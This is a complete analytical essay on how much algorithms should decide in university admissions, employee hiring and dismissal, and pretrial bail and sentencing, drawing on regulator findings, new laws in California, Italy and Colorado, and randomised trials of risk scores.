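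The model's tendency to score towards the middle matters more in admissions than in coursework, because a selective university is looking for the strongest applicants. Suppose that an essay deserves 12 points but a tired reader gives it 8. If the model gives it 9, the scores are close enough that nobody else reads it, and the applicant misses the check that should have helped them. Meredith Broussard of New York University, quoted in Dnes.bg's *AI чете есета, подпомага за подбора на студенти в САЩ*, worries that AI scoring rewards predictable essays. Corsi and colleagues did find that machine marks depended more on linguistic features than human marks did.

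### When applicants use AI too

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had used an essay-scoring engine since 2019. Its supplier trained the engine on scores from the university's strongest evaluators, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). The engine rated only the quality of the writing, from 1 to 4, so staff could read for content. Staff could override the score, and the university didn't use it to eliminate applicants in a first round.

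These limits were careful by the standards of this field, but applicants and parents were still angry when the student newspaper revealed the practice in 2025. According to EdScoop's *UNC uses AI to auto-score enrollment application essays*, the university's media office replied that it had no legal obligation to read essays at all. That was beside the point, because applicants thought they were writing for a person and the university had not clearly told them that software would also score their essays.

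The university later stopped the automatic scoring for a different reason. CNN reports that so many applicants were using AI writing tools that the ratings had become less useful. If software corrects everyone's grammar, admissions staff can learn little about an applicant from a grammar score, even an accurate one.

Human scores have the same weakness. The Duke Chronicle (2024) reports that Duke University stopped giving essays a numerical rating in 2024 because of generative AI and paid admissions consultants, though staff still consider the essays. Georgia Tech has dropped its supplementary essay. Its admissions director told WSB-TV that this was partly because of AI and the amount of online advice that makes essays sound alike (*Georgia universities remove essay requirements as applicant numbers rise*).

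The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) responded by automating a different stage. Applicants who submit a research project answer an AI voice's questions about it on video, and faculty and admissions officers watch the recording. About 10% of recent early applicants did this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026). The AI gathers information for people to judge. Applicants may find it odd to explain a project to a machine, but they get a chance to show that the work is their own, and the AI can interview more of them than faculty could.

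### Which parts of admission to automate

The University of Pennsylvania limits AI to tasks that are "administrative rather than evaluative", according to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*. That is roughly the right limit, but at some stages of a decision it is hard to tell the two kinds of task apart.

| Stage | What software can do with little supervision | What a person should do |
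|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collect transcripts, find missing documents, record interviews | Decide whether to accept unusual evidence |
| Analysing it | Work out transfer credits, check a score against a published cut-off | Judge essays and personal circumstances; approve any method of comparing grades between schools |
| Choosing | Match applicants to places from preferences and priorities that people have set | Select applicants when there is no published rule |
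| Carrying out the choice | Send offers and update waiting lists | Answer appeals |

Comparing grades between schools is the administrative use most likely to cause trouble. Penn's administrative uses include ensuring that staff interpret different grading scales consistently. At Syracuse University, which began using AI in this admissions cycle, software converts applicants' grades to a uniform scale and drafts a short summary of each application. Ofqual's calculation was also meant to make grades from different schools comparable, so this task can be more than clerical. A conversion that only translates a 20-point scale into a 4-point one needs little supervision. But if it marks applicants down because their school is lenient, officials should approve and publish the method, and applicants should be able to see the result.

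Software that summarizes applications also needs care. Stony Brook University is testing software that picks out facts such as an illness or a parent's death, so that staff can take them into account when they read the grades. This could help applicants whose most important information is on the last page of a recommendation letter. It could also hurt applicants whose circumstances the software misses, if a busy reader trusts the summary and skips the letter. Having staff decide a random sample of applications without the summaries would show how often this happens.

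Paying people to read application essays can add only a few dollars per application. The University of Michigan received more than 115,000 applications for 2026 and spends $500,000 a year on part-time essay readers, according to Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays*. That is about $4.35 an application, not counting permanent staff. Suppose that giving a place to the wrong one of two applicants does $5,000 of net harm. The readers are then worth their cost if they prevent one such mistake in every 1,150 applications. A university that can't afford this could ask for fewer essays, so that a person can read all of them.

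## How much should an algorithm decide in hiring and dismissal?

No single level of automation suits every decision an employer makes about a person, because the stakes and norms change from one decision to the next. Software may decide who sees a job advert, and recruiters then decide whom to interview and hire. Years later, a manager may have to decide whether to discipline or dismiss someone who was hired this way.

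Sourcing, or finding candidates, is the step in hiring that people notice least. Missing one job advert rarely matters much, and hardly anyone expects a human to choose who sees each one. But small effects can add up across a population. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook adverts for different jobs, all aimed at the same audience. In the most extreme cases, Facebook's software showed lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85% female. People can't appeal if they don't know an advert was never shown to them, and the pattern is visible only in the totals, so sourcing needs audits more than it needs human approval.

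A dismissed employee loses an income they rely on and may have to explain the dismissal to later employers. Employees also expect to hear what they have done wrong and to give their side before anyone decides. Screening job applications falls somewhere between these two, and it is where employers automate most and where the law is least settled.

### Is an early rejection less pivotal than a dismissal?

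The ICO's *Key findings*, part of the regulator's 2026 report on recruitment, describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. The average applicant has a 1% chance of being hired, so an applicant wrongly rejected by the first filter loses on average 1% of what the job would have been worth to them. A wrongly dismissed employee loses all of it, which makes the dismissal a hundred times as serious by this measure.

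But the average is misleading for the strongest applicants. Dagnino argues in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, a commentary on a new Italian decree, that exclusion has the same impact on a candidate whether it comes early or at the end. That is true of someone who would otherwise have got the job. For everyone else, the loss depends on their chances at that point, which might rise from 1% at the start to 20% when five candidates per job reach the interview and 50% when two remain.

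A single first-round rejection rarely determines whether someone finds a job, but repeated rejections by the same model can. Someone who applies for 50 jobs, with an independent 1% chance at each, has about a 40% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). If the employers share a model that wrongly rejects this person every time, the person loses that whole 40% chance, almost as much as a finalist loses when wrongly turned down.

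Being dismissed is usually worse than being turned down for a job, because people build their lives around a job they have. They may have moved house for it or taken on a mortgage. Reviewing dismissals carefully also takes much less time in total, because there are usually far fewer of them than applications. Reading 10,000 applications for five minutes each takes 833 hours. A company that dismisses 20 people a year could spend five hours on each case and use 100 hours.

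### What the UK regulator found

In 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers that it thought were likely to be using automated recruitment tools, according to the *Introduction* to its findings. It dealt with them in online meetings or by email. Most employers thought they were unlikely to be making solely automated decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 probably were. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

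That is 43% of the group, but the share among all British employers could be very different. The ICO picked these employers by searching the web and reading case studies on suppliers' sites, then checking privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. *Recruitment rewired* stresses that employers took part voluntarily and that the work was not an audit or investigation. The ICO examined how employers made decisions but not what happened to applicants, so its findings can't show whether the tools rejected the wrong people.

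The findings explain how so many employers misjudged their own systems. A typical tool gives each candidate a "fit" score based on a written application, a test or a recorded interview. A hiring manager sees the scores on a dashboard and selects people for the next stage by hand. Employers took this manual selection as proof that a human had made the decision. But managers with many applications often had little reason to open the low-scoring ones.

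The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a case study of a hiring tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and could have read every answer. A green candidate in the same round may still get a human decision.

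In a survey of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment professionals, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO cites the survey, which comes from Zinc, a company that sells background checks.

Employers who mistakenly thought that a human was deciding hadn't set up the safeguards for applicants that the law requires for automated decisions. Most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too vague to tell candidates how the employer was using their information. Many employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which would be a good start if applicants knew that an automated decision had been made about them.

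The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards. People who choose the scoring weights in advance don't count as meaningfully involved, because they don't yet know anything about the applicant.

For a first filter with thousands of applicants, the second option is often better. A manager who has to review 9,000 files already marked red will probably agree with nearly all of the marks, because of automation bias and lack of time. The employer would pay for the review, and the applicants would lose the safeguards that apply to automated decisions, since the law would no longer class the decision as automated.

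### When a fixed rule does the rejecting

The ICO leaves one kind of automatic rejection out of these rules. Many employers start with yes-or-no questions, which recruiters call "kill questions", about the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. Software rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO says this rejection isn't a "decision" in the legal sense, because the software enforces a static rule without evaluating the candidate.

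This exemption is hard to reconcile with the ICO's own factory example, in which a static rule for setting pay does count as an automated decision. It also treats requirements the employer chooses, such as a degree for a receptionist, the same as those Parliament sets and the employer must follow, such as the right to work in the country. Canada's directive is better because it exempts only rules that come from the law.

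Fixed rules also make mistakes that are quick to correct. An applicant may tick the wrong box, or have a foreign qualification that is equivalent to the British one. Someone should be able to change the answer before the shortlist closes, without having to reconsider the whole application.

### The employers' case and the hiring experiments

Employers mainly want help with the volume of applications, which is growing because applicants now use AI to write and send more of them. If a recruiter costs £24 an hour, spending five minutes on an application costs £2. Reading 10,000 applications for 100 jobs therefore costs £20,000, or £200 per job. A graduate scheme can afford that, but it is a serious expense for a call centre that replaces half its staff every year.

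They also argue that software treats applicants more consistently than tired recruiters do. People surveyed for the ICO accepted that automated decisions could be fairer and less biased. Employers told the regulator that the tools had shortened hiring and improved retention. Their reports are weak evidence on their own, because employers often change other things when they introduce a new tool. Experiments and careful comparisons are more useful.

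The best-known comparison of managers' judgment with a hiring test is *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018). It covers 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs and introduced an online test at different times. The test marked applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. After firms introduced it, the people they hired stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still make exceptions, for instance by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available, but those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner.

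If the managers had been using good information that the test lacked, their exceptions should have improved the results. The finding suggests that many of them were instead following mistaken hunches or preferences. But the firms didn't assign managers at random, length of service is only one measure of a good hire, and the test was much simpler than today's systems. The study is a reason to doubt unrestricted overrides in hiring for routine jobs with high turnover, where firms can collect plenty of outcomes to learn from, but it is much weaker evidence about choosing a head of research.

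In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines, to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed the interviews and made every hiring decision. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after a month. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI.

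The transcripts suggest this happened because the AI drew out more job-relevant information, which gave the recruiters more to go on. This is strong evidence for automating the gathering of information in this kind of hiring, but it is no evidence for automating the choice, because people still made every hiring decision. A month is also a short time to judge a worker, and applicants for a senior post might resent being interviewed by software.

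A third experiment let AI influence who went forward. For *Better Together* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior software developer job to either the usual CV screening by recruiters or a structured video interview led by AI. Candidates from both routes then had the same final interview, with people who didn't know which route they had taken. About 53% of those from the AI route passed, compared with 29% of those from the CV route. Five months later, top applicants from the AI route were also more likely to have found a new job (23% compared with 18%).

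Part of this gain may have come from interviewing applicants at all. A CV shows where somebody has worked, while an interview can test whether they understand the work, and the experiment had no route in which humans held the early interviews. An employer could fairly reply that it could never afford to have people interview 37,000 applicants, so CV screening is the realistic alternative. In that case, the experiment is stronger evidence that cheap interviews are valuable than that a machine has better judgement.

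The pass rate also doesn't measure how many good candidates the AI turned away. A filter can improve the average quality of the candidates it passes and still reject hundreds who would have done the job well. The AI route tended to select younger applicants with less experience. That may be right for a junior post, but an employer should check this pattern before using the same system for other jobs.

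Language models bring a further problem when applicants use them too. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models tend to select CVs they wrote over others. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Real recruiters may use the models differently, but applying a filter consistently does not make hiring fairer if the filter favours applicants for their choice of software.

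### The applicants' case

The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that an application may be rejected before a recruiter can review it if it scores below a set threshold. The applicant has no chance to make their case and usually isn't told why they were rejected. They can't tell whether they lacked a skill, worded a true answer badly or were scored by a faulty model.

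When an algorithm screens applications, applicants lose the chance that somebody will notice something unusual, such as a career break with a good explanation. Recruiters missed many of these, but they didn't all miss the same ones. Applicants don't lose a detailed explanation of the decision, because employers gave few reasons before they had algorithms, and many never replied at all.

The American case *Mobley v. Workday* tests who is responsible when this happens. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

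Workday replied that employers, not their software supplier, make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly given it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated, and Workday denies that they did.

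Like the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the agency theory makes it harder for a supplier and its customer to blame each other. This matters particularly when someone is rejected repeatedly, because no single employer can see that the same person has been rejected a hundred times, though Workday might be able to.

But discrimination law answers only part of the applicants' complaint. It can help someone whom a model rejected because of their age, or disadvantaged along with others their age. It doesn't give a 25-year-old with a misread CV a right to have anyone reread it.

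### Where new laws put the human

In 2026 California, Italy and Colorado each passed a law about automated decisions at work. The table compares when these laws, and the UK's rules as reformed in 2025, require a person to be involved.

| Law | Screening applicants | Making an offer | Discipline and dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 947 | Not covered | Not covered | Before the decision, if the employer relies mainly on the system |
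| Italy, Decree 179 | Excluded | A person decides | A person decides |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Afterwards, on request | Afterwards, on request | Afterwards, on request |
| UK GDPR | Afterwards, on request, if solely automated | Same | Same |

In California, from 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and if that person can't, the employer may not use the system's output. *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) also requires the employer to tell the employee that it relied on the system and that a human corroborated the result, and to give a contact for questions.

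The stakes of losing a job explain part of this law, but not why it also covers minor discipline. A written warning can be trivial, yet people expect a manager who accuses them of misconduct to have looked into it. The law protects this norm only weakly, because the reviewer may corroborate the output using the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse scanner loses its connection for an hour and the system marks a worker as idle. The reviewer sees an idle hour in the scanner log and confirms the warning. The law doesn't require the reviewer to talk to the worker, which would have revealed the fault.

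An earlier version of the bill, as it stood in February 2026, was stricter and required a natural person to make the final decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). Corroborating a decision is a smaller job than making one, because the reviewer starts by assuming the algorithm's output is probably right.

Enforcement is weak too. According to an article in the National Law Review, employees can't sue for lost wages or distress under the act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check costs an employer $100, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a penalty is above 20%, though punitive damages and legal fees could change that calculation. Under the act's one strong provision, once somebody shows that the employer used a system, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or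 that it followed the rules. Employees could rarely prove the opposite themselves.

**Italy.** Legislative Decree 179, in force since 23 October 2026, goes further by requiring a person with real and independent authority to make the final decision to hire someone, change their terms or dismiss them. The same requirement covers disciplinary measures and performance assessments. The Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) adds that employees can't waive it, even by consenting, and that a decision that breaches it is void.

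The ban on waivers suggests that Italian legislators wanted to protect a norm about authority as well as prevent mistakes. If accuracy were their only concern, they would have less reason to stop an employee from agreeing to have a reliable system assess their performance. The ban also has a good practical reason, since few employees can safely refuse when their employer asks for consent.

But the decree excludes searching for and selecting candidates, even when this keeps someone from reaching the next stage. Dagnino reports that this exclusion appeared only after the draft had gone to parliament for an opinion, and calls it pragmatic, since screening is one of the main tasks employers automate without involving a person. Dagnino also asks whether an employer could let AI narrow the field to two candidates and have a human choose between them on the AI's recommendation. Software would then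 make nearly every decision before the final one.

The calculation above shows why the final choice is a poor place to draw the line. A candidate whom software removes from the last three has almost as much to lose as one whom a manager removes from the last two. A better rule would require a person from the interview stage onwards, when there are few enough candidates for someone to consider them all.

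The exclusion doesn't let Italian employers automate screening as they like, because data protection and discrimination law continue to apply, according to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*. Article 22 of the GDPR still restricts solely automated rejections, although Dagnino notes that European guidance had accepted that the article's exceptions might cover recruitment. Employees can ask a person to explain a decision and the part that AI played in it, but a lawyer quoted in Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026) thinks it unclear whether applicants can. The EU's AI Act also includes a right to an explanation, but a regulation passed in 2026 postponed it to December 2027.

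Declaring a decision void also works better for dismissals than for rejected job applications. An employee whose dismissal is void can argue that they still have their job, but an applicant whose rejection is void would at most be a candidate again for a job that somebody else already has.

Colorado's SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, covers employees and job applicants. It replaced a 2024 act and dropped that act's duty of care, risk management programme and impact assessments, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Employers must give notice before they use a covered system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* says employers must also describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The person affected can then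 correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review.

Colorado's law sets its scope by the stakes. It covers "consequential" decisions, whether or not people expect a human to make them. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* explains that the duty to give notice applies when a system materially influences a decision, even if it doesn't decide alone. This reduces the incentive to add a token reviewer to avoid the duty.

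Its weakness is that an employer could use most of the 30 days and may have filled the job by then. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that employers have to offer review only where it is commercially reasonable, and that only the attorney general can enforce the act. Reviews might be affordable even for an employer with 9,900 rejected applicants. If 5% of them asked, and each review took 20 minutes, the total would be 165 hours, a fifth of the time needed to read every application once.

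California and Italy define the systems their laws cover in ways that may exclude simple rules. California's definition refers to processes derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI. Italy uses the EU's definition, which requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, as Greenberg Traurig's *Italy’s Legislative Decree No. 179 Addresses AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. An employer's software might instead just count late arrivals and apply a rule, written by a person, that dismisses anyone who is late six times in a year. An employee who was late because of a train strike still needs a chance to explain, so a law that protects the right to a hearing should cover this software as well as models learned from data.

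### A level for each step

These considerations suggest different levels for different steps, again on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and only for the choosing stage.

| Step | Level | Most important safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Showing adverts and finding candidates | 7 or 8 | Regular audits of who sees them |
| Checking a fixed requirement | 7 | A quick way to correct an answer |
| Screening with a learned model | 7, if the rejection is provisional | Reasons, and a reply before the shortlist closes |
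| Choosing after an interview | 3 | A person assesses every interview |
| Making an offer | 3 | A named manager compares the finalists |
| Giving a warning | 4 | The manager checks the facts with the employee |
| Dismissing someone | 2 | A hearing before the decision |

The provisional rejection is the unusual entry. Software would tell applicants within a day that they were not on the shortlist and which requirements or answers had counted most against them. They would have a week to correct a mistake or add a missing fact, and a person would read the replies before the shortlist closed. Applicants would get something like a hearing while they could still be shortlisted.

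Letting rejected applicants reply is practical only if most of them don't. If 5% of 9,000 did, and each reply took 15 minutes to handle, the employer would spend about 113 hours on replies. If AI tools replied automatically for half of the applicants, it would spend 1,125 hours, more than it would take to read every application. The employer would then have to accept only corrections of specific errors, such as a wrong date or an overlooked certificate, which software could separate from general pleas.

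Replies won't reveal every fault, since many applicants will assume the rejection was fair. The employer should also have recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores. If they read 200 and would have interviewed ten, roughly 450 of the 9,000 rejected applicants were probably worth an interview. Recruiters will disagree about some of them, and the firm may not have had room to interview them anyway. But if the ten have something in common, such as a career break, the employer has found a fault in the model that it can correct for everyone.

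Given the results in the Philippines, AI can lead early interviews, as long as applicants can ask for a person instead and a person assesses the answers. The case is weaker for the tools the ICO found that predict personality from someone's language and tone of voice. Even if the prediction were accurate, a rejected candidate would have no way to respond to it, because nobody can correct a tone of voice as they could a date.

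For dismissal, software can collect attendance records and list the options that the contract allows, but it shouldn't recommend one. A manager who has read a recommendation to dismiss may find it hard to listen to the employee with an open mind. Most firms also dismiss too few people for a recommendation to save much time. When a firm wants to dismiss hundreds of people at once, its managers will be under the same pressure as recruiters with thousands of files, but the firm should take longer rather than automate more.

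## How much should an algorithm decide in criminal justice?

In many countries, a camera measures a car's speed, software reads the number plate, and a fine arrives by post. Some police forces have an officer confirm the photograph, but nobody exercises much judgement. No country lets software decide whether a defendant committed murder. Most decisions in criminal justice fall between these two.

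| Decision | What it depends on | What the person can lose | Who people expect to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding fine | A measured speed and a fixed limit | Some money | Anyone who applies the limit correctly |
| Where to send patrols | A forecast of where crimes will happen | Little directly, though residents may face more stops | Police commanders |
| Bail | A forecast of what the defendant will do before trial | Days or months of liberty, perhaps a job | A judge or magistrate |
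| Sentence | Blame, deterrence and future risk | Often years of liberty | A judge |
| Parole | A forecast, and conduct in prison | More months or years in prison | A parole board |
| Verdict | Disputed evidence about what happened | Liberty and reputation | A jury or judge |

Severity explains only part of the difference between the first row and the last. A first-time shoplifter may pay a smaller fine than a driver caught by a speed camera, yet courts don't automate shoplifting verdicts. Legislators have already made the difficult judgements about speeding by setting the limit and the fine, so a device only needs to measure the car's speed. A driver who disputes the reading can usually ask for a hearing. A shoplifting trial may depend on whether the defendant forgot to pay or never meant to. No device can measure that, and only a court has the legal authority to decide it.

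Nobody reviews most official decisions. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) argue in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* that the legitimacy of these decisions therefore depends on people having good reason to trust officials to follow principles such as impartiality, and a way to challenge decisions they distrust. A speeding fine requires little trust because it is easy to challenge. A model that learned its rules from examples does not guarantee that people will have good reason to trust it or a way to challenge its decisions.

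Deciding where to send patrols also relies on a forecast, but the forecast is about places, so there is no one person to give a hearing to. Software can reasonably do most of this work if somebody audits the results. Auditors should look especially for feedback loops, because officers record more crime where they spend more time, and the software may then send them back to the same places. Stopping someone is a separate decision, and the officer needs grounds specific to that person.

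Bail, sentencing and parole decisions are harder to automate because each requires a forecast, which software can make, and a judgement, which it can't. Researchers have learned most from bail, where American law often requires judges to base their decision only on a forecast.

### How a pretrial score works

After an arrest, an American judge often takes only a few minutes to decide whether to release the defendant until trial. The judge may release them on a promise to return, or require a deposit, known as cash or money bail. A defendant who can't pay stays in jail.

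Dozens of places give judges the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender, according to the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. Each fact adds a whole number of points. The totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a warning flag for violence. Each place sets its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation.

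Some cities have built their own pretrial risk tools. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes one in a large mid-Atlantic city. It scores each defendant's risk of missing court, up to 73 points, and risk of a new arrest, up to 30, then groups each score into six bands. It always recommends detaining defendants in the top band for a new arrest, about 16% of all defendants. The judge also sees facts that the tool doesn't score, such as homelessness or a description of the charge, and may reject the recommendation for any reason.

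Turning a prediction into a recommendation is a policy choice. Kentucky's risk score for defendants, for example, ran from 0 to 24, and 14 or more counted as high risk. In June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without money bail for every defendant who scored below 14. That covered 90% of defendants, although judges had been releasing only 32% on those terms. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Both cut-offs are consistent with the same predictions, so legislators could not choose between them on data alone. They chose the higher one because they wanted more people released.

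Pretrial risk scores predict only moderately well. If one released defendant later misses court or is arrested again and another doesn't, the scores rank the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, according to a review of six such scores that *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

### The case for letting the algorithm decide

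The best-known argument for automating bail is a 2018 analysis of New York City by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, who trained a model on past cases and simulated the results of following it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the city could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Racial disparities could have fallen at the same time.

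These gains are possible because judges ranked defendants poorly. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than the next riskiest defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than them, probably because it applied their habits more consistently.

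All these figures are estimates, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed someone for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom, so it is risky to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record.

The researchers partly solved this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 75 of another 100. Because cases were assigned at random, the two groups should be similar. The outcomes of all 90 people the lenient judge released are known, and 15 of them missed court. Suppose the algorithm would have jailed the 15 of those 90 it rates riskiest, and six of them missed court. That leaves 75 people released, nine of whom missed court. If 12 of the strict judge's 75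 missed court, the algorithm did better at the same release rate.

This comparison doesn't require any guesses about the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed. But an algorithm with full control over bail would release some of them, and the researchers could only test a range of assumptions about how those people would behave.

Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm make the decisions where those mistakes occurred would have improved the results. Whether it should make every decision depended on how bad one considers jailing people compared with the misconduct that jailing prevents.

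### What happened when judges saw the scores

The New York simulation shows what would happen if judges followed the algorithm, but real judges can ignore it. In Kentucky, judges did respond to an algorithm's recommendations. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the 2011 law, which changed the recommendations but not the scoring method. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for defendants who got the new recommendation, and hardly changed for the high-risk group. Part of the rise may have come from judges who hadn't looked at the risk levels before the law required it. After allowing for this, Albright attributes to the recommendation itself a 30% to 40% rise in release without money bail among defendants near the cut-off.

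The recommendation gave judges almost no new information, yet it affected their decisions. Albright's explanation is that it shields judges from blame, because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. The effect also appeared among people charged with misdemeanours (minor crimes) who had no risk factors and whom any judge could see were low-risk. Some judges may instead have taken the recommendation as an instruction from the legislature, which would produce the same pattern.

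Elsewhere the effect was smaller or didn't last. In a large Texas county, a new score reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but the effect was gone after two months (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*).

Randomised trials give the most reliable evidence. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court officials called commissioners saw the PSA in a random half of bail hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, an early analysis from 2020, describes the experiment as the first real-world trial of its kind in criminal justice.

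In 2018, PBS Wisconsin followed a hearing that shows why a trial needs so many cases. The commissioner thought it was a close call whether to require cash bail from a man facing several misdemeanour charges, but followed the recommendation to release him without it. The man came to court two months later, then broke his promise in October. Whether the recommendation counts as right or wrong depends on when the follow-up ends.

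The final results, published by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, were disappointing for supporters of the score. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, they released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But new crime occurred in 28% of the cases where commissioners had the score and 27% of those where they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't differ significantly either.

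Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and cash bail had little effect on how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without cash bail but behave if they had to pay. If bail changes so few people's behavior, even a perfect forecast can't improve outcomes much.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that judges in a newer trial, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, were generally harsher than the PSA. Where the PSA recommended release without cash bail, the paper's figures imply that judges granted it about 20% of the time when they didn't see the recommendation and 28% of the time when they did.

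Imai and colleagues argue that ordinary risk scores predict the wrong outcome for a judge's purposes, because they predict what happens if the judge does nothing. A judge needs to know whom a measure such as cash bail would help. Some high-risk people would be arrested again whether or not they had to pay bail, and bail might make others more likely to offend, perhaps because they lose a job. For someone who forgets court dates, a text message reminder might help more than jail.

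### Accuracy, leniency or inconsistency?

Judges may reject a recommendation because they have information the algorithm lacks, because they value something it doesn't account for, or just because they are inconsistent, and there is evidence of all three.

**Accuracy.** Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city. The judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, much as in the New York example. On average, judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The version accepted by the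 *Review of Economic Studies* repeats the 90% figure.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money than the rest did, and less to demographics such as race. They were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show which ones beat the algorithm, so it would be hard to let only those judges override the score.

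These judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted under five minutes and often included no questions to the defendant. The result is therefore strong evidence against letting judges decide from written reports without guidance, but weaker evidence about what a judge could learn from a proper hearing.

In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that showing the judge the score didn't reduce the judge's errors, and that following it automatically would have increased them. Following the score would more often have meant requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble.

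The two results conflict less than they seem to, because only the mid-Atlantic study held the release rate constant. The Dane County system recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, without seeing the recommendation, imposed it in about 25%. A system that recommends cash bail more often will also recommend it wrongly more often, even if it ranks people well. So an algorithm can rank defendants better than most judges and still make worse decisions if officials set the cut-off in the wrong place. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model did worse than the judge, though language models have improved so much since 2024 that this may no longer hold.

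**Leniency.** Sentencing in Virginia is the clearest case of judges pursuing a different aim from the one the algorithm was meant to serve. In the early 2000s, the state added a risk score to its guidelines for non-violent felonies to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the score, but imprisonment did not fall and public safety did not detectably improve.

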